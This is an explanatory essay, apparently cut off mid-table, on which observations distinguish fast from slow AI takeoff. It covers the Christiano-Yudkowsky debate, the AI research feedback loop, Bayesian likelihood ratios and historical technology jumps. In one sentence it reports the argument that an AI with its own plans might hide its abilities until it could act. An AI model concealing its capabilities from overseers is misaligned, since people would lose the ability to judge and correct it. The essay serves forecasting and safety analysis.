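# Which present-day observations discriminate between fast and slow AI takeoff

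## What the fast and slow takeoff hypotheses say

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The fast takeoff hypothesis is that this takes months or less, and that AI has a comparatively small effect on the world beforehand. The slow takeoff hypothesis is that AI transforms the economy over several years before growth becomes explosive. Even in a slow takeoff, the world economy would grow much faster than it ever has.

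Fast and slow takeoff require different preparations. Scott Alexander (2022) points out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that if takeoff is slow, people will see it coming. Developers can then test systems slightly below human level, and governments can respond while there is time. If takeoff is fast, there will be little warning, and methods for controlling AI must be ready before anyone can try them on the systems that matter.

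An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs on a large body of text or practice tasks. Compute is the hardware and processing power that developers use to train models, run experiments, and run finished models (inference). A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for comparing models by score.

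### From Good's argument to a testable definition

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine better than people at every intellectual task could therefore design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

Good's argument leaves the pace open, and the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on a blog in 2008. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions building on one another over decades or longer and no single moment of change. Yudkowsky expected AI, once it was roughly human-like, to reach superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) in between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

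In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for the gradualist side in an essay called *Takeoff Speeds*, using a definition that someone could in principle check. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 percent. Christiano claims that the world will pass through 19 percent growth on its way to 100 percent, and that people will live with it long enough to notice.

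Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because slightly worse things are easier to build. The slightly worse one will still be very useful, so it will already have changed the world by the time the more powerful one is built. He thought most technologies had developed like this, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

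Christiano's definition measures output, but much of the argument about takeoff concerns ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier defined takeoff as the time from human-level to superintelligent AI. He called it fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months to years, and slow if it took decades to centuries. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the two definitions give different results if ability advances rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys it. An eighteen-month takeoff inside a laboratory would be moderate by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's.

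Conversely, a takeoff that counts as slow can still happen quickly. A calculation in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, assumes that AI output adds to human output and triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 1 percent of human output to 100 percent. That rise alone nearly doubles the economy, and ordinary human growth takes it slightly past double, so Christiano's condition narrowly holds and takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples each year instead, takeoff counts as fast, though anyone living through it would find the difference hard to notice.

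### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky replied in September 2021, first in a running commentary on the essay and then in a live written exchange with Christiano. He first objected to the word "slow". Christiano had argued that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous, because the impact comes sooner only if one counts back from the arrival of superintelligence. People who believed in slow takeoff usually expected the large impact later, counting forward from 2021. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024) also criticizes the word, arguing that readers will take it to mean that advanced AI is a long way off, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

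He also did not accept world output as the thing to forecast. His central expectation was that growth would stay at around 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone, so economic statistics would never record the years of very fast growth. If what machines produce after that point counts as output, he was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the much faster growth.

Part of Yudkowsky's case is that AI can do more than people allow it to do. AI may design a vaccine in an hour, but vaccines are now delayed by approval rather than design. Self-driving cars could work for years before regulators let most people buy one. Alexander adds another of Yudkowsky's reasons, that an AI with its own plans might hide its abilities until it could carry those plans out. In both cases, AI's abilities could grow smoothly while its output stayed flat.

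The deeper objection is that ability may rise sharply past certain thresholds. Yudkowsky's favourite example is the human brain, which is only modestly different in design from a chimpanzee's but achieves vastly more. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building tools, so large gains in those abilities were still available. AI companies constantly select for usefulness and would find such gains early. Alexander, who was otherwise sympathetic to both men, was persuaded that the chimpanzee analogy deserves little weight. That seems right, since it is a single case and evolution was not selecting for the abilities that AI companies select for.

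Self-improvement is harder to set aside. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so the acceleration will start gently. Yudkowsky replied that a tiny difference in design can produce opposite outcomes, as in a nuclear reactor. If each neutron sets off 0.999 further neutrons on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size after ten thousand rounds and eventually dies out. At 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold in the same number of rounds and keeps growing without limit.

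The arithmetic is correct, but it counts rounds, while the dispute is about calendar time. At a factor of 1.001, the reaction needs almost 700 rounds to double, which is quick only because each round takes a small fraction of a second. A round of AI research, in which someone devises an improvement, tests it and trains the next model, has so far taken far longer. Christiano therefore expected to see AI double the pace of the whole field, then double it again after perhaps six more months, then again after three. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to a year, so Christiano's scenario also ends in an explosion. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much would happen before it.

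### The loop inside AI research

By 2026 most of the argument had moved to one mechanism, the software intelligence explosion, in which better software drives a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while computing hardware and human staff are held fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for looking at software first. First, AI is improving quickly at AI research and development, which is mostly digital work with clear measures of success. Second, a company can use better software almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

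In this loop, AI systems take over some of the tasks in AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. That work yields better algorithms, better training data and more efficient ways of running models. The next generation of AI can then do more of the research tasks, and the same hardware can run more copies of it or run them faster. Both changes enlarge the effective research workforce that develops the generation after that.

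Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands. Once research is fully automated, efficiency gains at even the current pace would multiply this AI workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much.

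In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses an economic model of research to show why a large workforce does not guarantee acceleration. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output AI delivers per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back research, however much automated labour the company has. If only capability improves, AI can do nearly every task, but a fixed stock of compute is spread more thinly across them. Progress is therefore limited by whichever improves more slowly. When Tadepalli fed estimates of recent progress into the model and varied them within their uncertainty, an intelligence explosion followed in 49 percent of the simulations. The model covers only the replacement of human thinking and leaves out shortages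 of compute for training and experiments, which could stop an explosion that it predicts.

A software intelligence explosion also differs somewhat from a fast takeoff. Tadepalli's definition requires growth to keep speeding up but sets no deadline. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for a case where advances that would have taken years arrive in months or less. Someone who expects a slow takeoff can accept that the loop will happen but think it will run slowly at first. A fast takeoff could also happen without the loop, if a single discovery took AI past the kind of threshold Yudkowsky had in mind.

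### What could slow the loop down

Chan and colleagues list four frictions.

Research has diminishing returns because people find the easy ideas first. In many sciences, maintaining the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers, and additional researchers tend to duplicate one another's work. Whether a growing AI workforce would overcome these effects depends on the returns to research, *r*. If *r* is above one, fully automated research would accelerate.

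Compute and data also limit progress. Researchers need hardware to test ideas. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence available suggests that a software-only explosion cannot happen. Compute is less of a limit if small experiments predict well enough what works at large scale, but nobody outside the AI companies knows which is the case. The supply of internet text is also on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress, though in mathematics and coding, models can now learn from attempts that a computer checks automatically.

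Tasks that are hard to automate can limit how much AI speeds up a whole project. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10 percent at their old speed, the project goes only ten times faster, however good the AI gets at its share. Any further speedup has to come from shrinking the human share, and there is very little evidence on which tasks will be hard to automate.

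Finally, some processes take time no matter how many researchers work on them. A large training run, for example, can last three months or more. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model after its main training or by making training more efficient, but how much they can avoid is an open question.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the loop could overcome all four, but they call the evidence preliminary and in places indirect. The group includes senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the work first-hand and have a stake in how people see it.

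Others expect the frictions to prevent any dramatic acceleration, even after AI does all the research. Sarma and colleagues call this the "persistent bottleneck" position. On this view, a decade or more might pass between AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field, because ideas run short or because limits in hardware, data or theory slow progress. This position is easy to confuse with slow takeoff, but Christiano expects a dramatic acceleration that begins early and builds. An observation that counts against an abrupt jump may therefore support the bottleneck view as much as it supports Christiano's, or more.

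### When, how fast and how smoothly

People arguing about takeoff often conflate the questions of when it starts, how fast it goes after that, and whether progress is continuous. A person can answer any one of these without committing to an answer on the others.

News that AI is improving quickly is mainly evidence about when takeoff will start. Someone could consistently think that AI will match human researchers within two years and then take five more to leave them far behind. Discussing *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which very powerful AI arrives soon, Sarma and colleagues point out that reaching human level soon does not imply a sudden leap afterwards.

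A continuous takeoff can also be fast. "Continuous" means that no single step is large compared with the steps before it, but many small steps can still cover a great distance in a short time. Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. The comparison describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with clearly superhuman AI within another year. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the label "continuous, but fast" for such trends. World output over ten thousand years fits a single accelerating curve, yet on that scale the Industrial Revolution still looks like a sudden explosion.

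A smooth curve of AI performance is thus weak evidence about takeoff speed. It counts against a fast takeoff that depends on a sudden discovery, but much less against one that depends on the research loop, because the loop could produce a smooth curve that becomes very steep.

### What each view expects

The views separate most clearly when one follows them through the automation of AI research.

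| | Before AI can automate AI research | While AI takes it over | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | AI improves, perhaps steadily; the economy stays near its usual growth rate | Progress speeds up steeply within months, mostly inside AI companies | AI far beyond human ability within months or less; any economic transformation comes later |
| **Slow takeoff** | AI speeds up research slightly, then noticeably; use and revenue climb | Progress speeds up over years; world output doubles within four years | Explosive growth, in a world that AI has already transformed |
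| **Persistent bottlenecks** | AI improves and takes on more research tasks | Automation offsets the growing difficulty of new ideas; the pace changes little | A decade or more before AI is far beyond human ability |

The three views differ only modestly in the left-hand column. Under all three, AI can improve steadily, write more and more code and take over pieces of research. The views diverge in the middle column, which describes a stage the world may not have reached. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion by September 2026, though newer systems were probably approaching it.

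In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find near-term observations that would test their views against each other. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicted extraordinary events at the end but ruled out nothing before then. Yudkowsky asked what Christiano's view ruled out in the near future. One of the few tests they found was a year of 10 percent world economic growth clearly caused by the spread of AI. Yudkowsky said his view did not rule out such a year, but agreed that it would sound much more like Christiano's prediction coming true. Christiano observed that someone who bet on fast takeoff might not win until it was too late to collect.

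Evidence from AI research is ambiguous in a different way. A rising share of automated work looks like the start of the feedback loop, but as Sarma and colleagues point out, companies may also need that automation just to keep up their present pace as ideas get harder to find. Telling these apart requires looking at how fast AI is improving as well as how much of the work it does, and the companies hold most of the relevant records.

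How much an observation made today helps to discriminate between the hypotheses depends on when takeoff starts. Suppose the world economy is growing at its ordinary rate and AI will take over AI research within a year. That growth is then strong evidence against slow takeoff, since little time remains for a four-year doubling before the explosive phase. If full automation is fifteen years off, all of these views predict the same ordinary growth today.

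## How to tell whether an observation favours one hypothesis

An observation discriminates between fast and slow takeoff only if it is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. The two main standards for judging this are Bayesian comparison, which compares the observation's probability under each hypothesis, and severe testing, which considers how likely the test was to expose a hypothesis if it was false. The standards usually agree, but they can disagree about patterns found by searching through data, which are common in arguments about AI.

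### The likelihood ratio

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them with Bayes' theorem. For two rival hypotheses, the theorem is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. If E is an observation and P(fast | E) is the probability of fast takeoff given E, then:

P(fast | E) / P(slow | E) = [P(fast) / P(slow)] × [P(E | fast) / P(E | slow)]

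The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if takeoff is fast divided by its probability if takeoff is slow. A ratio above 1 favours fast takeoff, and a ratio below 1 favours slow takeoff. Someone who gives fast takeoff a probability of 1/3 and slow takeoff 2/3 starts with odds of 1 to 2 for fast takeoff. An observation with a ratio of 4 multiplies those odds by 4, to 2 to 1, which raises the probability of fast takeoff to 2/3.

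Suppose both sides gave a 90 percent probability to AI solving a famous mathematical problem by a certain date. If AI solves it, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or one, so the odds of fast versus slow takeoff don't change. The achievement may be astonishing, and it may be a reason to expect takeoff sooner, but it isn't evidence about how fast takeoff will be. Failure would be equally uninformative, because both sides gave it a 10 percent probability.

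If an event is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, its absence must count as evidence for the other. Suppose an event has a probability of 30 percent under fast takeoff and 10 percent under slow takeoff. Seeing it gives a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of fast takeoff. Not seeing it gives a ratio of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, which is weak evidence for slow takeoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on confirmation describes a psychiatrist who ignores this rule in a child abuse case, treating both the child's report of abuse and the child's silence as evidence of guilt.

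An observation can also be surprising under one hypothesis without favouring the other. In *Weight of Evidence*, I. J. Good describes an urn of 100 balls, some black and some white, from which a player draws one ball at a time and puts it back. If half the balls are black, 90,000 draws will produce a result at least as far from 45,000 black balls as 45,300 less than 5 percent of the time. Many researchers who saw 45,300 would therefore reject an even split. But the closest alternative is an urn with 51 black balls, which would produce 45,900 black draws on average, and 45,300 is about 400 times less probable under that alternative than under an even split. The result is therefore strong evidence for the even split. Likewise, an event that believers in slow takeoff did not expect supports fast takeoff only if it was more probable under fast takeoff.

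### Measuring the weight of evidence

Good's simplest example is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die as with the fair one, and each other number is four fifths as probable. If thirty throws produce ten sixes, the likelihood ratio is ten factors of 2 multiplied by twenty factors of 4/5, which is about 12 in favour of the loaded die.

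Good defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the ratio, so that separate pieces of evidence can be added up rather than having their ratios multiplied. Alan Turing called the unit a ban when the logarithm has base 10, and a tenth of it a deciban. Each six adds about 3 decibans and each other number subtracts about 1. Using unrounded values, the thirty throws total 10.7 decibans. One deciban corresponds to a ratio of roughly 5 to 4, which Good thought was about the smallest difference in evidence that human judgement can detect.

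The table shows how far some ratios move a person who starts at even odds. The labels follow a conventional scale reproduced in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022).

| Likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans | A probability of 50% becomes | Conventional label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | No evidence |
| 2 | 3 | 67% | Anecdotal |
| 5 | 7 | 83% | Moderate |
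| 20 | 13 | 95% | Strong |
| 50 | 17 | 98% | Very strong |

Neither takeoff hypothesis comes with a formula for, say, an AI company's revenue, so somebody has to judge the probabilities, whereas with dice they follow from the hypotheses. Good expected people to find the ratio easier to judge than the two probabilities separately. He suggested dividing the evidence into pieces and checking that the separate judgements are consistent, for example by imagining that the pieces had arrived in a different order. He also regarded ranges of probability as more fundamental than exact values. For takeoff, a ratio "somewhere between 1.5 and 3" is more defensible than a ratio of 2.2.

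A likelihood ratio compares only two hypotheses, but there are at least three about takeoff, since persistent bottlenecks might prevent any dramatic acceleration. Suppose someone thinks all three equally probable, then observes something that has a probability of 20 percent under fast takeoff, 40 percent under slow takeoff and 80 percent under persistent bottlenecks. The observation favours slow over fast takeoff by 2 to 1, but it lowers the probability of slow takeoff from 33 percent to 29 percent because it is even more likely under persistent bottlenecks.

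### Severe tests

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Deborah Mayo (2018) builds on an idea of Karl Popper's to develop a different standard. She argues that data are evidence for a claim only if they fit the claim and the test was very likely to produce a worse fit if the claim was false. If a method would have produced the same agreement whether or not the claim was true, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test".

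Ten sixes in thirty throws meet both conditions for the claim that the die favours sixes. Ten is the average for the loaded die, and if the die was fair, the test would very probably have shown it, because a fair die produces fewer than ten sixes 98 percent of the time. When AI solves the mathematical problem that both sides expected it to solve, the result fails the second condition for slow takeoff, because there was also a 90 percent chance of AI solving the problem if takeoff was going to be fast.

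The severity of a test depends on the exact claim. The same ten sixes are a poor test of the stronger claim that the die shows a six at least a third of the time, because a die that falls just short of that still produces ten or more sixes in about 57 percent of attempts. The likelihood ratio favours the loaded die over a fair one by 12 to 1, but over a die that shows a six a quarter of the time by only 1.7 to 1. Similarly, data about AI can severely test the claim that progress has sped up but hardly test the claim that takeoff will last months rather than years, since slow takeoff also involves acceleration.

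### Where the standards disagree

The two standards conflict when someone chooses a hypothesis after looking at the data. Mayo takes an example from the statistician Richard Royall, who defended likelihood ratios as the measure of evidence. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck of cards, turns over the top one and finds the ace of diamonds. This was certain to happen if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, but had a probability of 1/52 if the deck is normal. The likelihood ratio is therefore 52 in favour of the trick deck. Had another card come up, the ratio would also have been 52 in favour of a deck containing only copies of that card.

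Royall accepts this result. He thinks that what an observation is evidence for is a separate question from what to believe. The card favours the trick deck, but anyone who thought such a deck very improbable beforehand should still doubt it. Mayo replies that a method that always finds strong evidence against a normal deck has not tested the deck.

A Bayesian can extend Royall's analysis by considering all 52 possible trick decks, one for each card. If they treat each trick deck as equally likely, the probability of drawing the ace of diamonds from a trick deck is 1/52, the same as from a normal deck, so the likelihood ratio between "some trick deck" and "a normal deck" is one.

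The same calculation applies to a trend break found by trying many dates. Suppose a researcher suspects that AI progress has sped up but does not know when. They try fifty possible dates and report the best, which has a likelihood ratio of 12 over a steady trend. If the other 49 dates have an average ratio of 0.8 and all fifty were equally plausible beforehand, the ratio for "a break at some date" is the average over all fifty, which is about one. The results are therefore almost no evidence for a break, although a reader who sees only the best date would think the evidence strong.

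Mayo has three objections to relying on prior probabilities in this way. First, she wants to give a hypothesis less credit when someone picked it to fit the data than when they stated it in advance, but its prior probability may be the same in both cases. Second, explanations invented afterwards are often very convincing, so people may not give them the low prior probability this approach requires. Third, she thinks the fault is in the test, which had lost its capacity to find errors, however believable the hypothesis is.

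Averaging over the alternatives answers much of the first objection, provided the researcher discloses the whole search. The second objection is harder to answer in the takeoff debate, because most people who study the data already hold a view and can easily find a reason why the best-fitting date was the natural choice. It therefore makes sense to measure the strength of the evidence with the likelihood ratio, then check how easily the same procedure would have produced the result if nothing had changed.

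The philosopher C. S. Peirce made such a check in the nineteenth century. Playfair had found a formula connecting the specific gravities of elements with their atomic weights, but he had adjusted it to fit in half the cases. Mayo describes how Peirce matched the specific gravities with the atomic weights of the wrong elements and found about as many agreements as Playfair had. A researcher looking for a trend break can similarly run the search on artificial data with a steady trend. If the search often finds breaks as large as the reported one, the reported break is poor evidence that the trend changed.

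Repeated checking causes a related dispute. Suppose there is no effect, and a researcher repeats a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate after each new observation until it reports one. By Mayo's figures, the chance of a false alarm is 19 percent within ten observations and 32 percent within fifty. A researcher who never stops is certain to get one eventually. Someone who tests for an acceleration after every new AI model has the same problem. Yet many Bayesians hold that the stopping plan does not affect the evidence, because it does not change the likelihood ratio.

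Researchers have a partial defence against misleading evidence in a result that Good credits to Turing, which is that the likelihood ratio in favour of a wrong hypothesis over the true one averages one. With a fair die, for example, the ratio for "loaded" is 2 on one throw in six and 4/5 on the other five, which averages to one. The probability that the evidence will ever favour a wrong hypothesis by 20 to 1 or more is therefore at most one in twenty, however often the researcher looks. This limit holds only if the researcher fixes the rival hypothesis in advance. A researcher who chooses it after seeing the evidence, as with the trick decks, can get a ratio of 52 every time.

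Mayo's standard also has a weakness. Van Dongen and colleagues discuss her example of a water plant whose cooling system normally discharges water at about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, where 153 degrees would be an emergency for the surrounding ecosystem. If the average reading is 152, the claim that the water has passed 153 degrees has a severity of only 16 percent. They point out that the severity would be the same if the normal temperature were 100 degrees, even though a reading of 152 would then be clear evidence of something close to an emergency. They conclude that a test must compare a claim with specific competitors, and that a test is severe when the competitors make precise and sharply different predictions.

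### Vague hypotheses

The psychologist Paul Meehl used weather forecasts to show why precision matters. One forecaster predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. In a thirty-day month, 4,060 patterns of rain fit the first forecast and only one fits the second, so a success for the second forecaster is far more impressive.

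A likelihood ratio favours a precise hypothesis over a vague one when the precise prediction is correct. This is because the probabilities a hypothesis gives to all possible outcomes must add up to one, so a hypothesis that allows many outcomes can give only a little probability to each. Suppose there are five possible levels of AI investment in some future year. A vague hypothesis gives each level 20 percent, while a precise one gives 60 percent to one level and 10 percent to each of the others. Observing the level with 60 percent would favour the precise hypothesis by 3 to 1, and observing any other level would favour the vague one by 2 to 1.

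Van Dongen and colleagues show the same effect with an imaginary medical trial of two treatments. Their vague hypothesis is that treatment A succeeds less than half the time and treatment B more than half. Their specific hypothesis puts A's success rate between 20 and 30 percent and B's between 70 and 80 percent. They compare each hypothesis with a model that allows any success rates, using results in which A succeeds a quarter of the time and B three quarters. With forty patients, these results favour the vague hypothesis over that model by a factor of 3.9 and the specific hypothesis by a factor of 16.5. With only eight patients, they already favour the specific hypothesis by a factor of 4.4. More patients would hardly help the vague hypothesis, because it covers a quarter of the combinations of success rates that the comparison model allows, which limits its factor to 4. But results outside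 the specific hypothesis's narrow range would count heavily against it.

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view ruled out nothing before the end. Even if he is right, observations can still count for or against fast takeoff. It becomes somewhat less likely whenever a definite prediction of slow takeoff comes true, and somewhat more likely whenever one fails. Observations can strongly support fast takeoff only if it yields risky predictions of its own that come true. Both sides can also make a prediction less definite afterwards by changing an auxiliary assumption, a further premise they needed to derive it.

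### Evidence that shares a cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only when the observations are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that someone who knew which hypothesis was true would learn nothing about one observation from seeing another. Three independent observations, each with a ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, and raise a probability of 50 percent to 89 percent. If all three have the same cause, so that seeing one makes the others certain, the combined ratio is only 2 and the probability rises to 67 percent.

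Most real observations partly overlap with earlier ones, so the correct method is to judge each new observation given the ones before it. Suppose a new AI model sets a record on a mathematics benchmark, and that this has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of fast takeoff. The model then sets a record on a coding benchmark. Knowing about the first record, believers in fast takeoff would have given the second a probability of 90 percent, and believers in slow takeoff 85 percent. The second record therefore has a ratio of 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, and the two records together have a ratio of only about 2.1.

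Agreement between measurements is strong evidence when they have no fault in common. Mayo describes coming home from a trip and finding that three different scales all show a weight gain of four or five pounds. Any one scale might be wrong, but all three also register correctly when she picks up three one-pound books, so her conclusion is more reliable than any one of them. Ten AI benchmarks rarely have this independence, because the same few companies train the models tested on all of them, and often train with such tests in mind.

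Different kinds of evidence are worth more than further examples of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives the example of testing whether all mammals carry a certain gene. Finding it in tigers and elephants supports the claim more than finding it in tigers and lions, because closely related species may share a gene that other mammals lack. For takeoff, national economic statistics and measurements inside AI companies are less closely related than two benchmarks, but even they share a cause. A surge of spending on computing hardware can raise investment figures, improve models and speed up research. Multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for each of these effects would count the surge three times.

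### What companies choose to publish

The likelihood in the ratio should be the probability that the observation was made and reached the public, not just that the event happened. If someone throws fifty fair dice thirty times each, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one shows ten or more sixes. If they then report only that die, they have what looks like a severe test, even though fair dice were likely to produce such a result. Mayo compares this to an investment firm that picks many portfolios of shares at random and advertises only the one that did best.

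When AI companies publish only some of their results, those results can be weaker evidence than they appear, even if all of them are true. Suppose ten companies each measure how much AI has sped up their research. Each has a 30 percent chance of finding a large speed-up if takeoff will be fast and a 10 percent chance if it will be slow, independently of the others. If a company chosen in advance reports a large speed-up, the likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of fast takeoff. If outsiders know only that at least one of the ten found a large speed-up, the ratio is about 1.5, because the chance of that is 97 percent under fast takeoff and 65 percent under slow takeoff.

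The same published figure can support either hypothesis, depending on what the other companies measured and would have published. If outsiders know that all ten companies made the measurement, that any company with a large speed-up would have published it, and that only one did, the other nine results also count as evidence, each with a ratio of 0.7/0.9. Together with the single report, they give a ratio of about 0.31, which favours slow takeoff by more than 3 to 1.

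Outsiders seldom know why a company publishes or withholds a figure. It may publish an impressive one to attract investors, or hide it for fear of competitors or regulators. When the motives are unclear, silence has a likelihood ratio close to one, and a single published figure should be given a ratio much closer to one than its face value suggests. A company reduces this problem if it commits in advance to publishing a measurement at regular intervals, whatever the result.

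### Evidence that everyone already knows

If an observation is already certain when people assess a hypothesis, Bayes' theorem implies that it can't count as evidence. Its probability is 1 whichever hypothesis is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Their standard example is the slow shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about it for decades when Einstein explained it with general relativity in 1915, yet physicists took it as strong support for his theory.

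One answer is that the new evidence was the discovery that general relativity implied the shift. Einstein stressed that he had derived the shift without special assumptions. Almost anyone could have made a theory fit Mercury's orbit by adding enough of them, so such a fit would have meant little. Critics reply that scientists regarded the orbit itself as the evidence, not the discovery that the theory implied it. Another answer is to estimate how probable a person would have thought the observation if they had not known about it.

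By December 2026, everyone in the takeoff debate knows that AI has improved quickly and that the world economy has not yet grown explosively, and people now describe both hypotheses in ways that fit those facts. A fair likelihood ratio therefore requires a guess at what each side would have expected some years earlier, but hindsight distorts such guesses. A forecast written before the outcome avoids this problem because it records what its author expected.

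## Jumps in narrow systems, and bets recorded in advance

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how both men drew on the history of technology. Christiano's examples were chess programs, ships and computers, which improved steadily. Yudkowsky's included nuclear weapons, the first aeroplane and two systems from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. There are so many inventions to choose from that either side can find examples that support its view. It is more informative to measure how far a system departed from the previous trend, or to check forecasts that people recorded before they knew the outcome.

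### Chess, Go and proteins

Chess and Go programs have Elo ratings, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75%. The research group AI Impacts surveyed technological trends in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The survey includes the ratings of the best chess program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018, and no program was more than ten years ahead of the trend. Grace (2020) remarks in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary of the survey, that the curve is so smooth that a program four years ahead in 2008 stands out.

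Go is a less clear case. In a discussion with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano estimated the size of AlphaGo's jump, and his estimate roughly doubled as they talked. He began with a 2014 graph that showed Go programs gaining about one stone (the traditional unit of handicap) a year since 1980. The best programs of 2012 played like strong amateurs. The first version of AlphaGo, about four years later, was four or five stones better, which is close to the old trend.

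DeepMind kept improving the system. Christiano estimated that its strongest successor, from 2017, was seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, with about three of those due to extra computing power. He concluded that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of schedule. He then redid the calculation in Elo points. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, and the 2017 system was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, so DeepMind had made sixteen years of progress in five and was eleven years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware and made a further allowance because DeepMind rated its systems by having them play one another, which exaggerated the gaps at the top. His adjusted estimate was seven to nine years, which he later raised to about ten.

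Yudkowsky worried that someone had searched through the possible measures for one that made AlphaGo look predictable. The trend line dates from before AlphaGo, so this objection applies only to the choice between stones and Elo, which changed the answer by several years. Yudkowsky also thought that going from strong amateur to the top professional level in four years was an enormous leap in any unit. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes, argued that progress had stalled with the method earlier Go programs used, which was to choose moves by simulating many possible games. The trend continued only because DeepMind found a new method, and nothing in the trend guaranteed that anyone would.

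Christiano attributed the jump to money. Few people had worked on Go programs, and DeepMind put far more engineering into AlphaGo than any earlier team had put into theirs. When a rich company enters a neglected field, it can make years of progress at once by doing what others could not afford. Christiano therefore expected far fewer such jumps if AI attracted hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. By this reasoning, AlphaFold is also weak evidence, since academic groups had done most of the work on predicting protein shapes before DeepMind arrived with a company's resources.

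If Christiano is right about the cause, AI research today should progress more like chess than like Go, because the leading companies already spend heavily on it. But he gave this explanation after the event, and it is incomplete. Heavy spending produces the improvements that people know how to look for, and earlier teams had not made the new method in Go work.

### Jumps in past technologies

To find a base rate for sudden progress, AI Impacts looked for inventions that might have caused a jump. For each one, it found a measure of performance with historical data, extended the earlier trend, and calculated how many years early each new record came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and was rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, so it came 95 years early.

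AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it represented at least 100 years of progress, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record could not plausibly continue it. Across 38 trends, it found 88 jumps of ten years or more, but only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust. These events included the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Twelve of the trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one large, robust jump.

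That percentage is too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that they thought likely to contain jumps and paid people for suggestions. Grace treats it as an upper bound. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by going through fifty technologies without looking for jumps in particular. He found big jumps in twelve, and guessed that about four of the fifty, or 8 percent, would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust.

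The size of a jump also depends heavily on what one measures, as three of the ten events show.

| Event | Where the jump appears | Where it shrinks or disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | About 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially | 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating |
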